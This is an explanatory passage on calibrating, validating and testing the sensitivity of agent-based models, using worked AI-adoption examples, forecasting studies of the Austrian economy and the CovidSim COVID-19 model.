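Janssen, Lee and Radtke (2009), in *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Commons Dilemma Experiments*, had better data because they could run experiments. People in a laboratory harvested from a shared resource, and the researchers identified three patterns in their behavior. Two simple rules, moving at random and grabbing greedily, did not match the patterns. A fuller model of how people move and harvest matched all three, but only with fewer than 0.1% of the parameter combinations. That percentage depends on how wide a range of values the researchers searched. It's more impressive that the surviving combinations also predicted the patterns in a new set of experiments.

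### Separating the two adoption models

Model A forecasts that nearly all firms will eventually use AI, while model B forecasts that only 30% will. Their forecasts of total adoption match for the first two years, but their predictions for individual firms differ. In both models, β is the yearly rate at which a firm with work for AI would adopt it if every firm it met had already done so. β is 0.7 in A and 2.6 in B, so such a firm would take about 17 months on average to adopt in A and under 5 months in B.

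A researcher could measure this directly. Suppose she finds 200 firms that have work AI can do but are not using it after the first year, and follows them through the second. The share that adopts should be

(s₂ − s₁) / (K − s₁)

where s₁ and s₂ are the adoption rates after one and two years. This is 3.8% in model A and 13.7% in model B, so she should see about 8 of the 200 firms adopt if A is right and about 27 if B is right. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. A survey of total adoption with five times as many firms could not separate the models even in the third year.

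She has to choose the firms by the work they do. In a random sample of all firms without AI, A and B predict nearly the same rate of adoption, 3.8% and 3.7%, because most of the firms in B have no use for AI and never copy anyone. She should also record how many adopters each firm deals with. If firms respond only to falling prices, those that deal with many adopters should be no quicker to adopt than similar firms that deal with few.

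### Weak points of the method

Matching several patterns is weaker evidence if the modeller chose them after seeing the model's output. If a wrong model has a 30% chance of matching each of 20 observations by luck, it will match about six, and a modeller who reports only those six can claim that the model matched every pattern. Setting the criteria in advance, as Railsback and Harvey did, helps prevent this. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* likewise registers the design of its comparisons.

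Topping and colleagues worked in the opposite order, starting with an existing vole model and changing its parameters, code and map until it matched the patterns. They also loosened the criteria for each successive set of patterns, partly because stricter fitting would have taken too long. In the final version, the males' longest movements averaged 41.9 metres, compared with 28.6 in the field, and the model still met their criteria for movement. They disclose all this and warn that fitting a model closely to field studies with poorly recorded conditions can make it less reliable elsewhere.

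Patterns are often connected. The sex ratio and age structure of a vole population, for example, both depend on which voles die. Topping and colleagues argue that patterns ought to be connected, even though matching two connected patterns may seem like matching one pattern twice. If each pattern depended on a different parameter, a modeller could adjust the parameters one at a time until everything fitted, and the good fit would not increase confidence in the model. It's harder to match several patterns that all depend on the same few parameters.

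Matching several patterns at once is a good answer to the worry about adjusting parameters, but connected patterns may eliminate the same rivals. In the trout study, the seasonal pattern alone would have eliminated the growth and survival rules, and the food-shortage pattern eliminated them again for the same reason. The expected maturity rule's score of six is therefore not twice as much evidence as the growth rule's three.

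The method also can't eliminate a rival model that nobody has thought of. The Anasazi simulation that Epstein and his collaborators built followed the rises and falls of the real population quite well, which seemed to support its rules for how households behave. In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, Janssen (2009) rebuilt the simulation and compared it with a model that has no household behaviour and only calculates how many households the valley could feed each year. The household rules improved the fit only modestly, and most of the fit came from two parameters that adjust the harvests. In the best fits the paper lists, both models multiply the original harvest estimates by a little over half. The simulation's match with the population record is therefore mainly evidence about harvests.

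Researchers can use automated searches to compare more rival models. *Multi-objective Bayesian inference in an agent-based model of zebrafish patterns* (2026) describes an automated comparison of 81 candidate rules for how cells interact in a model of the fish's patterns, which the researchers say would be infeasible by hand. The search suggested several alternatives to the published rules. Some conflicted with data already available when the original model was published, but at least one remained viable. Such a search still covers only the candidates that someone has specified.

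Few modellers seem to use the whole procedure. Gallagher and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, in June 2020 and found that the number of publications naming pattern-oriented modelling had not risen meaningfully in a decade, although the number on agent-based models had risen rapidly. They think newcomers struggle to identify suitable patterns, and they accept that some modellers may use the method without naming it. *List of Models in which Observed Patterns are Important*, a supplement to a textbook on agent-based modelling, notes that many publications claim to use the method but few used patterns to design their models.

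## How are a model's parameters fitted to data, and what does a good fit show?

Pattern-oriented modelling ends by discarding combinations of parameter values that fail to reproduce a pattern. Modellers can also set parameters in other ways. They first have to decide which parameters they can measure directly and which they must tune until the model's output matches data.

In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) measured most of their parameters. Their model of Austria has one agent for each of the country's 8.86 million residents, and firms in 62 industries. They used national input-output tables, which record what industries buy from each other, to set the materials each industry needs. Austrian law sets unemployment benefit at 55% of net income. Since income tax takes 21.34% on average and workers' social insurance 17.11%, they set the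 benefit at 0.55 × (1 − 0.2134) × (1 − 0.1711), or 35.9% of gross pay. A few values are rougher, such as their assumption that there is one government body for every four firms.

Researchers have to tune quantities that nobody can observe, such as how far firms trust their own forecasts. But data used for tuning can't also test the model. If a researcher picks the rate at which firms copy each other because it reproduces last year's AI adoption, the model is bound to match last year's adoption. If she instead measures the rate by following individual firms, the model could fail to match, so a match is evidence.

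### Simulated moments

Economists often tune parameters with the method of simulated moments. A moment, in this usage, is a summary statistic such as an average or a correlation. The modeller calculates some statistics from real data, runs the model many times with trial parameter values, and averages the same statistics over the runs. She then changes the values until the two sets of statistics are as close as possible. In symbols, she looks for

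θ̂ = argmin_θ (m − m̄(θ))ᵀ W (m − m̄(θ))

where θ is the list of parameters, m the observed statistics, m̄(θ) their simulated averages, and W a table of weights. A common choice is to give more weight to statistics that the data measure precisely. If the errors in the statistics are unrelated, the distance becomes

Σ ((m_i − m̄_i(θ)) / se_i)²

where se_i is the standard error of statistic i, the typical size of its sampling error. A miss of two standard errors adds 4 to the distance.

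Suppose surveys of 1,000 firms find that 4.2% use AI after one year and 7.4% after two. A researcher also follows 200 firms that have work AI can do but weren't using it after the first year, and 13% of them adopt it in the second year. In model A every firm can eventually use AI, and in model B only 30% can. The last column of the table shows the same copying model with the ceiling K and copying rate β tuned to match both survey figures exactly, which gives K = 0.146 and β = 6.4.

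| Statistic | Data (standard error) | Model A | Model B | Tuned to totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption after one year | 4.2% (0.6) | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Adoption after two years | 7.4% (0.8) | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Adoption in year two among the 200 firms | 13.0% (2.4) | 3.8% | 13.7% | 30.8% |
| Distance, totals only | | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Distance, all three | | 15 | 0.2 | 56 |

When the models are fitted to the totals alone, the best fit is a model in which only about 15% of firms ever use AI. The third statistic rules out both that model and model A, so the choice of statistics matters more here than the quality of the search.

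The search for parameter values can itself be difficult. In *BeforeIT.jl*, Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the Austrian model and tried to find the parameter changes that would raise its simulated growth. Changing each parameter slightly and measuring the effect worked over one quarter if the changes were small enough, but over four quarters it was unreliable at every size they tried. Firms in the model hire whole workers and buyers meet sellers at random, so a tiny change in a parameter can flip a hiring decision and make total output jump. Automatic differentiation, which calculates how growth responds to each parameter from the program's own operations, still worked over four quarters.

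### Approximate Bayesian computation

Simulated moments gives one best set of values. Often a modeller would rather know the whole range of values that are consistent with the data, and how probable each is. Bayes' rule would provide this if she could calculate the probability of the data for any given parameter values, but for most agent-based models nobody can write down that probability. Approximate Bayesian computation replaces the calculation with a large number of runs:

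1. Draw parameter values at random from the range considered possible beforehand.
2. Run the model with them.
3. Keep the values if the difference between the output and the data is below a tolerance ε, and otherwise discard them.
4. Repeat until there are enough accepted draws, often a thousand or more.

The spread of accepted values approximates the probability distribution of the parameters given the data. A very small tolerance makes the method slow because it rejects nearly every draw, while a large tolerance admits values that don't fit well.

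*Calibrating Agent-Based Models Using Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2022) tests its calibration method on Sugarscape, a model in which agents search a grid for sugar and starve if they don't find enough. The researchers first ran the model with the maximum sugar an agent could need set to 4 units per step and the maximum distance it could see set to 6 squares, and 66 of the 100 agents survived. They then tried to recover the two settings from the number of survivors. The most probable estimate was 4 and 7, and the true pair, 4 and 6, was almost as probable.

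This is equifinality again, but here the modeller can see it. In the adoption example, the same method applied to the two totals would accept ceilings from about 15% to 100% of firms, and a modeller who saw that range would be unlikely to report a ceiling of 15%.

### History matching

Approximate Bayesian computation wastes many runs on hopeless parameter values. History matching removes these first. For each candidate set of values x, the modeller calculates an implausibility score,

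I(x) = d²(z, f(x)) / (V_o + V_s + V_m)

where d is the difference between the observation z and the model's output f(x). The three terms below the line are the uncertainty in the observation, the variation between runs of the same model, and the model discrepancy, which allows for the model being a simplification. A large miss therefore counts for less if the measurements are poor or the model is very random. The modeller discards values that score 3 or more, recalculates the uncertainties for what remains, and repeats until no more can be ruled out.

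The cut-off comes from a rule that, for most common distributions, at least 95% of outcomes lie within three standard deviations of the mean. This formula uses a squared scale, on which three standard deviations correspond to 9, so a cut-off of 3 is stricter than the rule justifies and could exclude some correct values.

The paper measures how many runs history matching saves, using a model of birds that compete for 25 territories. The model has two unknown parameters, the chance that a bird scouts for a new territory and the chance that it survives the trip. History matching followed by approximate Bayesian computation took 3,185 runs, while an earlier study that used approximate Bayesian computation alone took over 11,000. In 91 further tests with artificial data, where the researchers knew the true parameter values, history matching cut the runs needed by about half. Its 95% intervals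 were slightly too narrow, containing the true scouting probability in 90% of the tests and the true survival probability in 93%. With the original data, history matching narrowed the range for survival but couldn't rule out any part of the range for scouting.

The same paper uses history matching to compare sets of rules in a model of Scottish cattle farms between 2000 and 2012, when medium-sized farms were disappearing. Four things might affect whether a farmer expands or shrinks the herd: having a successor, treating the farm as a secondary source of income, moving into tourism, and being able to hire a professional manager. Switching each on or off gives 16 models. With 1,600 runs, history matching reduced these to seven and then to four, all of which include successors and secondary income.

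The researchers then ran the four remaining models 100 times each and applied approximate Bayesian computation. At the first tolerance, they accepted 53 runs of one model and no runs of the others. At a slightly looser tolerance, they accepted most runs of two models and fewer than a quarter of the runs of the other two. The two models with the most accepted runs both let farmers hire a manager, which may explain why large farms became more numerous.

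The cattle study shows which models did best, but it is weaker evidence that any of them is good. In the last round, variation between runs contributed less than 0.01 to the denominator of the implausibility score, while model discrepancy contributed between 1.8 and 5.6. The researchers estimated that discrepancy from the average misfit of the candidate models, so a model was kept if it did not fit much worse than the others.

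### Estimating the distribution with a neural network

Neural posterior estimation is a newer way to get the probability distribution of the parameters. The modeller draws many sets of parameter values, runs the model with each, and records which values produced which output. She then trains a neural network to do the reverse, taking an output x and returning a probability distribution q(θ | x) over the parameters. Training minimises the average of

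−log q(θ | x)

over all the recorded pairs, so the network improves by giving high probability to the values that really produced each output. Finally, she enters the real data and reads off the distribution.

This method uses every run, including those that look nothing like the real data, and needs no tolerance. Once the network is trained, the modeller can enter new data without running the model again. But the distribution is only as good as the model, and the network may be unreliable if the real data don't resemble any of the simulated output.

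In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a macroeconomic model inspired by the Austrian one. They drew a million samples for each of eight versions of the model. One parameter sets how far firms take a shortage of workers into account when deciding how much to produce, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (plan fully around it). Before fitting, every value was equally likely, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Fitting the model to 23 years of economic data for Austria gave an average of 0.53 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the data only halved the uncertainty.

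The modellers chose three other settings by trying each combination and keeping the one with the smallest forecasting error for 1990 to 2013. In all 38 countries, the chosen settings switched off the rules by which a firm's own sales and costs affect its prices. Few people would conclude from this that real firms ignore their costs when setting prices. A parameter value can improve a model's forecasts without describing behaviour well, perhaps because it compensates for a mistake elsewhere in the model.

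### Why economists disagree about calibration

Economists who agree on the need to use data still disagree on where to use it. Windrum and colleagues compare three approaches.

In indirect calibration, modellers start with facts about the whole economy, such as the Beveridge curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when there are many job vacancies. They write rules for the agents that are as close as possible to what is known about real behaviour, then search the parameter values and keep every combination that reproduces the facts. They don't compare the parameters with measured values, because they doubt that a number in a simplified model has an exact counterpart in the world. The main objection is that very general facts are easy to reproduce, so almost any parameter values may pass.

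The economists Claudia Werker and Thomas Brenner start by setting a range for each parameter from existing evidence, with a wide range where evidence is poor. They then weight each version of the model by how well its output matches the data, and look for what the surviving versions have in common, with help from historians. This uses more evidence than indirect calibration, but if all the versions are bad, the best of them will be bad too. It also draws modellers towards things that already have data and away from things like a manager's mental picture of the market, which may matter a great deal to what a firm does but which no statistical office records.

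History-friendly modellers build a model around one industry's history, using case studies and even anecdotes to set the rules, parameters and starting conditions. Their best-known model reproduces the computer industry's move from mainframes to personal computers. Windrum and colleagues object that it mostly follows a single company, IBM, and that many other settings could have led to the same history. It's also unclear what we could learn from the model about a world in which IBM never made a personal computer.

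History-friendly modellers and their critics disagree about how typical the recorded past is. The modellers treat an industry's one history as a guide to how the industry works. Critics answer that chance may have shaped that history, and that a model should explain many cases, as a physicist would want to explain how leaves fall rather than the path of one leaf. The history-friendly approach can hardly be used for AI and jobs yet, because the history is only a few years long.

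### Overfitting and held-out data

A model overfits when its parameters have adjusted to chance variation in the data. The adoption model that matched both survey totals exactly is a small example. Suppose model A is correct, so the true adoption rates were 3.9% and 7.6%, and the surveys found 4.2% and 7.4% because of ordinary sampling error. Those errors made growth appear to slow early, so the exact fit put the ceiling at 15% of firms instead of the correct 100%. The overfitted model still fits the first two years of survey data better than model A does.

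The usual remedy for overfitting is to hold back some data, fit the model to the rest, and test how well it predicts the held-back data. The exact fit predicts 10.6% adoption in year three, and A predicts 14.3%. A new survey of 1,000 firms would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it would probably show that the exact fit is overfitted.

Tesfatsion's *Empirical Validation and Verification of Agent-Based Models* lists four aspects of validation: whether the inputs are realistic, whether the processes are realistic, whether the model fits the data used to build it, and whether it predicts withheld data. According to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), an agent-based model that Bergmann published in 1974 fitted US statistics for 1967 to 1970, but Windrum and colleagues still described predictive tests as uncommon in 2007.

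These tests matter more as models get larger, since a large model can produce very strange results. Meligrana and colleagues got simulated Austrian GDP to grow by about 150% in four quarters by changing 17 parameters, each between 0 and 1. They did this to test their software, but it shows how widely a model's results can vary within the permitted parameter values.

A held-out test is also easy to spoil. A modeller who checks twenty versions against the same withheld data and reports the best has used that data for tuning. The withheld years usually come from the same period as the rest of the data, so the test can't show how well the model would do after a structural break.

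### Forecasting a national economy

Poledna and colleagues ran the most influential held-out test of an economic agent-based model. They set up their model of the Austrian economy to match conditions in each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each starting point, and averaged the runs to forecast up to three years ahead. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared forecast error.

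They compared it with three standard methods. The simplest, AR(1), forecasts the growth of each series from its own growth in the previous quarter. VAR(1) forecasts eight series together, each from the previous values of all eight. The third is a DSGE model, the type central banks use, in which households and firms plan ahead optimally. Converted into errors of roughly a per cent of GDP, the results are:

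| Forecast horizon | VAR(1) | AR(1) | DSGE | Agent-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 quarters | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 1 year | 1.78 | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 2 years | 4.06 | 2.12 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| 3 years | 5.83 | 2.89 | 2.78 | 2.97 |

The agent-based model's forecast error was 13% larger than VAR(1)'s at one quarter ahead and 49% smaller at three years ahead. Neither difference was statistically significant, because 39 overlapping forecasts of one country contain little independent information. The agent-based model's error was close to AR(1)'s at all horizons.

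To forecast GDP, VAR(1) estimates nine parameters and AR(1) estimates two. VAR(1) can reproduce any AR(1) forecast by setting the other seven to zero, so it always fits past data at least as well. But its error three years ahead is twice AR(1)'s. Poledna and colleagues point out that VAR models with too many parameters typically forecast poorly, so AR(1) is the more demanding comparison for an agent-based model.

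Matching AR(1) is still an achievement for a model with millions of agents and mostly measured parameters, since small errors could easily have accumulated. But it isn't much evidence that the agents behave like real people and firms, because AR(1) does equally well and doesn't represent people or firms at all. The agent-based model also contains AR(1) rules, which its firms and households use to form expectations and the researchers use to project exports, imports and government spending.

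They also gave the models the actual future figures for trade and government spending. The simple statistical model's error at three years fell to 1.44. The agent-based model's error was 12% lower, but again the difference was not significant. About half of the long-run error had therefore come from not knowing what would happen outside the part of the economy that the agents represent.

*Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*, an earlier working paper by Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020), claimed that the model could "in the long run significantly outperform" the benchmarks. The published article claims only that the model can compete with them. It also acknowledges that the forecasts used final, revised statistics. Austrian input-output tables appear four to five years late, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time.

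### Later tests

Wiese and colleagues, with help from Poledna, ran the Austrian team's model for 38 countries from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017. Compared with AR(1), its errors were 3% to 12% larger for GDP, depending on the horizon, and 12% to 22% larger for household consumption, but about 30% smaller for investment. Their own tuned model had GDP errors 38% to 63% smaller than those of AR(1), and it beat the earlier model in 33 of the 38 countries.

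These figures aren't directly comparable with the Austrian ones. Wiese and colleagues calculated the error of each run and took the median, whereas Poledna and colleagues averaged their runs first. If a model's average forecast misses by e and its runs have a standard deviation of σ around that average, the typical squared error of a single run is about e² + σ². A model whose runs vary less will therefore score better on single-run error even if its average forecast is no more accurate. Some of the gain from tuning could have come from reduced variation between runs.

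They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under each model. For the tuned model, this calculation averages over all the parameter values considered possible beforehand, so it penalises the model if only a few of them fit well. About 65% of the comparisons favoured the new model, a much narrower lead than the forecasting errors suggest.

A model can also forecast growth well for one country and badly for its neighbour. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) presents a model with only about 2,000 agents, no estimated parameters and the same rules for every country. Its forecasts of Austria's annual growth missed by an average of 0.42 percentage points in the five years that Jaraiz classes as normal, slightly better than the 0.48 he cites for the best professional forecaster. Over all nine years the average miss was 1.22 points,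 which implies about 2.2 points in the other four. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which years will be normal. The model overestimated growth by an average of 3.7 points for Germany and 2.76 for France.

Jaraiz's model sets unemployment benefit at 80% of a worker's last wage in every country, whereas Poledna and colleagues derived a figure of 36% of gross pay from Austrian law. Jaraiz's model still produces good forecasts for Austria in normal years, so an accurate GDP forecast doesn't show that a model's inputs are right. Someone who used this model to study a cut in benefits would start from the wrong benefit level.

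Economists have since used the Austrian model to explain events as well as forecast them. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* describes a Canadian application that attributes inflation after the pandemic first to the rising cost of firms' inputs, then to expectations of further inflation, and finally to demand from other firms as the economy reopened. Forecasting tests don't check whether such an explanation is right. In the Austrian tests, an AR(1) model, which doesn't include input costs, expectations or demand, forecast inflation about as well as the agent-based model at every horizon.

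## Which results survive when the assumptions change?

A forecasting test checks a model with one set of rules and one set of parameter values. Someone choosing a policy also needs to know whether another defensible version of the model would lead to the same choice. Modellers check this with sensitivity analysis, which means changing their assumptions and running the model again. But they first need to know how much the results vary by chance when the assumptions stay the same.

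### How many runs are enough

In the earlier example of a district of 100 firms that copy each other, two firms have AI at the start. If every firm can eventually use AI, the number of adopters after two years averages between seven and eight over many runs, with a standard deviation of about four. If a training scheme raised that average by two, a modeller who ran the model once with the scheme and once without it would find fewer adopters with the scheme about one time in three.

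For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each scenario needs roughly

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With σ = 4 and δ = 2, that is 64 runs of each scenario. To detect a difference of one adopter, the modeller needs 256.

A modeler doesn't know in advance how much results will vary between runs (the standard deviation, σ), so she has to estimate it from trial runs. One method is to add runs until the ratio of the standard deviation to the average stops changing much. If the ratio is 0.42 after 10 runs, 0.28 after 500 and 0.21 after 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, then 1,000 runs are enough. This method doesn't work for results with an average near zero, such as a net change in jobs, because the ratio becomes huge and unstable. Many published studies use 100 runs or fewer because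 100 is a convenient number.

Too many runs can also mislead. With 100,000 runs of each scenario, a difference of a twentieth of a firm would be statistically significant. Extra runs reduce chance variation in the program's results, but they add no evidence about real firms. A significant difference therefore shows only that the program produces different results for the two scenarios.

Averages can also hide differences between runs. An average adoption rate of 50% could mean that every run ended near 50%, or that AI spread to every firm in half the runs and died out in the rest. These two cases call for different policies, so a modeller should report the distribution of results as well as the average.

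### Changing one number at a time

The adoption equation is simple enough to show what each method of sensitivity analysis finds. Let r = βK, the yearly rate at which adoption grows at first, be either 0.6 or 0.8, and let the ceiling K be either 30% or 100% of firms. If 2% of firms have AI at the start, the equation gives these adoption rates:

| Year | r = 0.6, K = 30% | r = 0.8, K = 30% | r = 0.6, K = 100% | r = 0.8, K = 100% |
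|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% | 7.8% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 29.1% | 52.7% |
| 10 | 29.0% | 29.9% | 89.2% | 98.4% |

The simplest method starts from one set of values and changes one parameter at a time. In year five, a higher growth rate adds 6.2 percentage points to adoption in the first column, and a higher ceiling adds 11.4. When both are higher, the equation gives 53% adoption, compared with the 35% expected from adding the two separate gains, because faster growth matters more when the ceiling is higher. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another, and changing one parameter at a time can't reveal it.

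Changing one parameter at a time also leaves most combinations of values untested. With two parameters, the possible combinations fill a square, and this method tests only points on a cross through its centre. The cross lies inside the largest circle that fits in the square, and that circle covers 79% of the square's area. With ten parameters, the largest ball that fits in the ten-dimensional box fills only about 0.25% of its volume. A modeller could vary all ten parameters this way and never come near the combinations that make the model behave differently.

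### Morris screening

Morris screening also changes one parameter at a time, but repeats this from many random starting points. For each parameter, the modeller records how much the output changes per unit of change in the parameter. She then calculates the standard deviation of these changes (σ) and their average size (μ*), ignoring signs in the average so that increases and decreases don't cancel out.

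In year five, raising the growth rate adds 6.2 points when the ceiling is low and 23.6 when it is high, so its mean absolute effect (μ*) is 14.9 and the standard deviation (σ) is 8.7. Raising the ceiling adds 11.4 points when the growth rate is low and 28.8 when it is high, so μ* is 20.1 and σ is again 8.7. The ceiling matters more on average, and the large σ shows that each parameter's effect depends on the value of the other.

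Screening 50 parameters from ten starting points takes only 510 runs, before any repeats to average out chance. A large σ can mean that a parameter interacts with others or that its own effect is curved, for example strong at low values and weak at high ones. The method doesn't identify which parameters interact, and it samples too thinly to measure how much of the uncertainty each parameter causes. Modellers mostly use it to find the few parameters that deserve a closer look.

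### Sobol variance shares

The Sobol method divides the variance of the output between the parameters. For a parameter X_i and an output Y, the first-order index is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the index, the modeller fixes X_i at one value, averages the output over all values of the other parameters, and repeats this for each value of X_i. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance of the output.

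In year two, the average adoption rate is 6.05% when r = 0.6 and 8.51% when r = 0.8. The variance of two equally likely values is the square of half the difference between them, which here is 1.23² or 1.52. The variance of all four results for year two is 1.78, so the growth rate accounts for 1.52 / 1.78, or 85%. The same calculation for the other parameter and the other years gives:

| Year | Growth rate alone | Ceiling alone | Interaction |
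|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| 5 | 32% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 99% | 0.4% |

The total-effect index adds a parameter's interactions to its own share:

S_Ti = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

where X_~i stands for all the parameters except X_i. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the modeller knew everything except X_i. In year five it is 42% for the growth rate and 68% for the ceiling. These add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. A parameter with a first-order index near zero can still have a large total effect, so a modeller should check the total effect before deciding that a parameter doesn't matter.

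The ceiling hardly affects adoption in year two but almost completely determines it in year ten, which is why models A and B agreed for two years and then diverged. Early data can contain almost no information about the parameter that governs the long-run forecast. Modellers who do their sensitivity analysis on the data they are fitting would therefore conclude that the ceiling is unimportant and might fix it at a convenient value, which would then determine the forecast. They should instead do the analysis on the output they intend to report.

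Epidemiologists have the same problem when they forecast the peak of an epidemic. Physics World's *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread* describes how Susanna Manrubia and colleagues fitted a simple model to a month of Spanish data from early 2020. The model matched the past well, but small differences in its parameters led to very different futures, some with cases falling and others with cases still growing exponentially. The forecasts also diverged when the team fitted the model to artificial data it had generated itself, so that the model was right and the data were perfect.

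Sobol shares depend on the ranges that the modeller chooses. If she believes that at least 90% of firms will eventually find a use for AI and lets this ceiling be either 90% or 100%, the ceiling's share of the variance in year ten falls from 99% to 53%. The method also assumes that the parameters vary independently, and it requires many runs. The standard design for 50 parameters, with 1,000 sample points, takes 52,000 runs. Variance is also a poor summary when the results fall into two separate clusters.

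Few modellers test their assumptions this thoroughly. Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Based Modelling of Social-Ecological Systems*, examined 29 published models of people and the ecosystems they use. Seven of the publications included some sensitivity analysis, but none did it systematically. Thirteen included little or no analysis of the model, or only compared scenarios. One team admitted it had spent its whole budget building the model and had nothing left to try other rules for its agents.

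### Changing the rules

The methods above only vary numbers, but a model's rules are assumptions too. To test a rule, a modeller has to write another version of the model and compare the results. The order in which agents act, the network that connects them and the way they decide are all worth testing, as is the wording of the prompt when the agents are language models.

Suppose each firm without AI decides once a year whether to adopt it, and does so with a probability of 0.7 times the share of firms that already have it. In one version, all firms decide at once, using last year's share. In another, they decide one after another in random order, so later firms can copy those that adopted earlier the same year. After five years, 24% of firms have AI in the first version and 45% in the second.

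But this difference mostly disappears if the modeller fits both versions to data. To grow as fast at the start as the second version, the first needs a copying rate of about 1.0 instead of 0.7, and it then reaches 48% adoption after five years. In both versions, nearly every firm ends up with AI. The order of decisions therefore affects what the copying rate means but has little effect on the forecast.

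The shape of the network matters much more. If the firms form a ring and each deals only with its two neighbours, AI can spread only at the edges of each group of adopters, so adoption grows steadily instead of exponentially. With the same copying rate of 0.7, adoption is 15% after ten years, compared with 96% when firms meet at random. Raising the copying rate until the ring matches the random-meeting model in year two brings adoption in year ten up to only 27%. Real firms don't form a ring, and a few long-distance links would speed up adoption a lot. Still, a modeller who hasn't measured who deals with whom can't make up for it by adjusting the copying rate.

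Changing the decision rule can change the results just as much, as it did when the copying and price models gave conflicting results about subsidies. A fair test is to fit each version to the same data, then check whether their answers to the study's question still differ.

### CovidSim

The best-known dispute over the assumptions of an agent-based model concerns CovidSim, which Neil Ferguson's team of epidemiologists at Imperial College London adapted from pandemic influenza code and used in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The program divides a country into one-kilometre squares, fills them with simulated people to match census data, and assigns each person to a household and to a school, university or workplace. Infection spreads through these places and through other contacts.

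The Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9, on 16 March 2020. It projected about half a million deaths in Great Britain if people did nothing. It also compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic without stopping its growth, with suppression, which makes cases fall, and concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy because mitigation would still exceed hospital capacity many times over. A week later the government announced a lockdown.

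It is unclear how much the report changed policy. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government had in effect made the decision the day before the report came out, and that the report was mainly meant to explain the difference between the two strategies. The government's own web page for the report says the modelling informed policy in the UK and other countries.

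The Imperial College London team did not at first publish the code for its COVID-19 model, which was about 15,000 lines long and came from decades of earlier models, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. In April 2020 the team released a version that it had reorganised with help from Microsoft and GitHub. Chawla's *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* reports that software engineers called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess". Imperial's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes the video game developer John Carmack, who had helped to clean up the code, as finding that the bugs were generally in parts of the program that nobody was using.

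Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then ran the new version. His results were mostly within 5% of those in Report 9. Part of the difference arose because he averaged ten runs, while Report 9 used only one. Relying on a single run is risky when simulating a district of 100 firms, but much less so for a country of more than 60 million people, where chance events largely cancel out once an epidemic is well under way.

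Eglen's check was narrow. *CODECHECK Certificate 2020-011* (Eglen, 2020), which he wrote for another Imperial analysis, explains that such a check doesn't cover whether the original calculation is correct. A program can return the same answer every time even if that answer depends heavily on a guess.

In 2021 the mathematicians Edeling and Crommelin and their colleagues published a study of how much CovidSim's results depend on its parameters. The program reads 940 numbers from its input files, but many, such as the vaccine settings, had no effect in the two suppression scenarios the study used from Report 9. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers tried 60 parameters in preliminary tests and kept 19 for the main analysis. They gave each one a range based on data or expert judgement, treated all values in the range as equally likely, and ran the model 3,000 times for each scenario.

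In both scenarios, schools close and social distancing begins when the number of new intensive care patients in a week passes a threshold, and these measures stop when it falls below a lower one. The thresholds are 60 and 15 patients in the stricter scenario and 400 and 300 in the looser one. For the stricter scenario, Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths, and the newer code gave 9,500 with the original settings. When the researchers varied the 19 parameters, the average was almost twice that, with a small chance of a death toll five or six times as high as in Report 9.

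The researchers also measured relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. It was about 20% for the inputs. For the number of deaths, it was 61% in the stricter scenario and 39% in the looser one, so the model roughly tripled the uncertainty in the first and doubled it in the second.

Exponential growth is a large part of the explanation. Report 9 considered values from 2 to 2.6 for the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. According to Ferguson, cases double every 5 days at the low value and every 3.8 days at the high value. After 30 days of unchecked growth, one infection becomes 64 at the low value and about 240 at the high value, so a 30% difference in the input produces a nearly fourfold difference in the output.

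Measured by Sobol shares, three parameters together explained about half of the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before sick people isolate, and how far social distancing reduces contacts. Interactions between parameters explained no more than about 20% of the variance. The value for social distancing was largely a guess. In an earlier paper, the Imperial team had assumed that distancing would cut most contacts outside home, school and work by 75%, and warned that there were no reliable estimates for such policies, even for influenza.

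The recorded deaths did not fit well within the range of results for either scenario, and the simulated epidemics took off later than the real one. The study held the reproduction number and the thresholds fixed within each scenario and did not vary the model's rules, so its spread of results understates the full uncertainty.

Ferguson accepts that Report 9 contained too little sensitivity analysis. CovidSim was slow and time was short, so the team varied only the reproduction number and the thresholds for starting and stopping measures. With more time, he says, it would have tried a wider range of assumptions about social distancing and household quarantine, and the 2021 study supports doing so for distancing.

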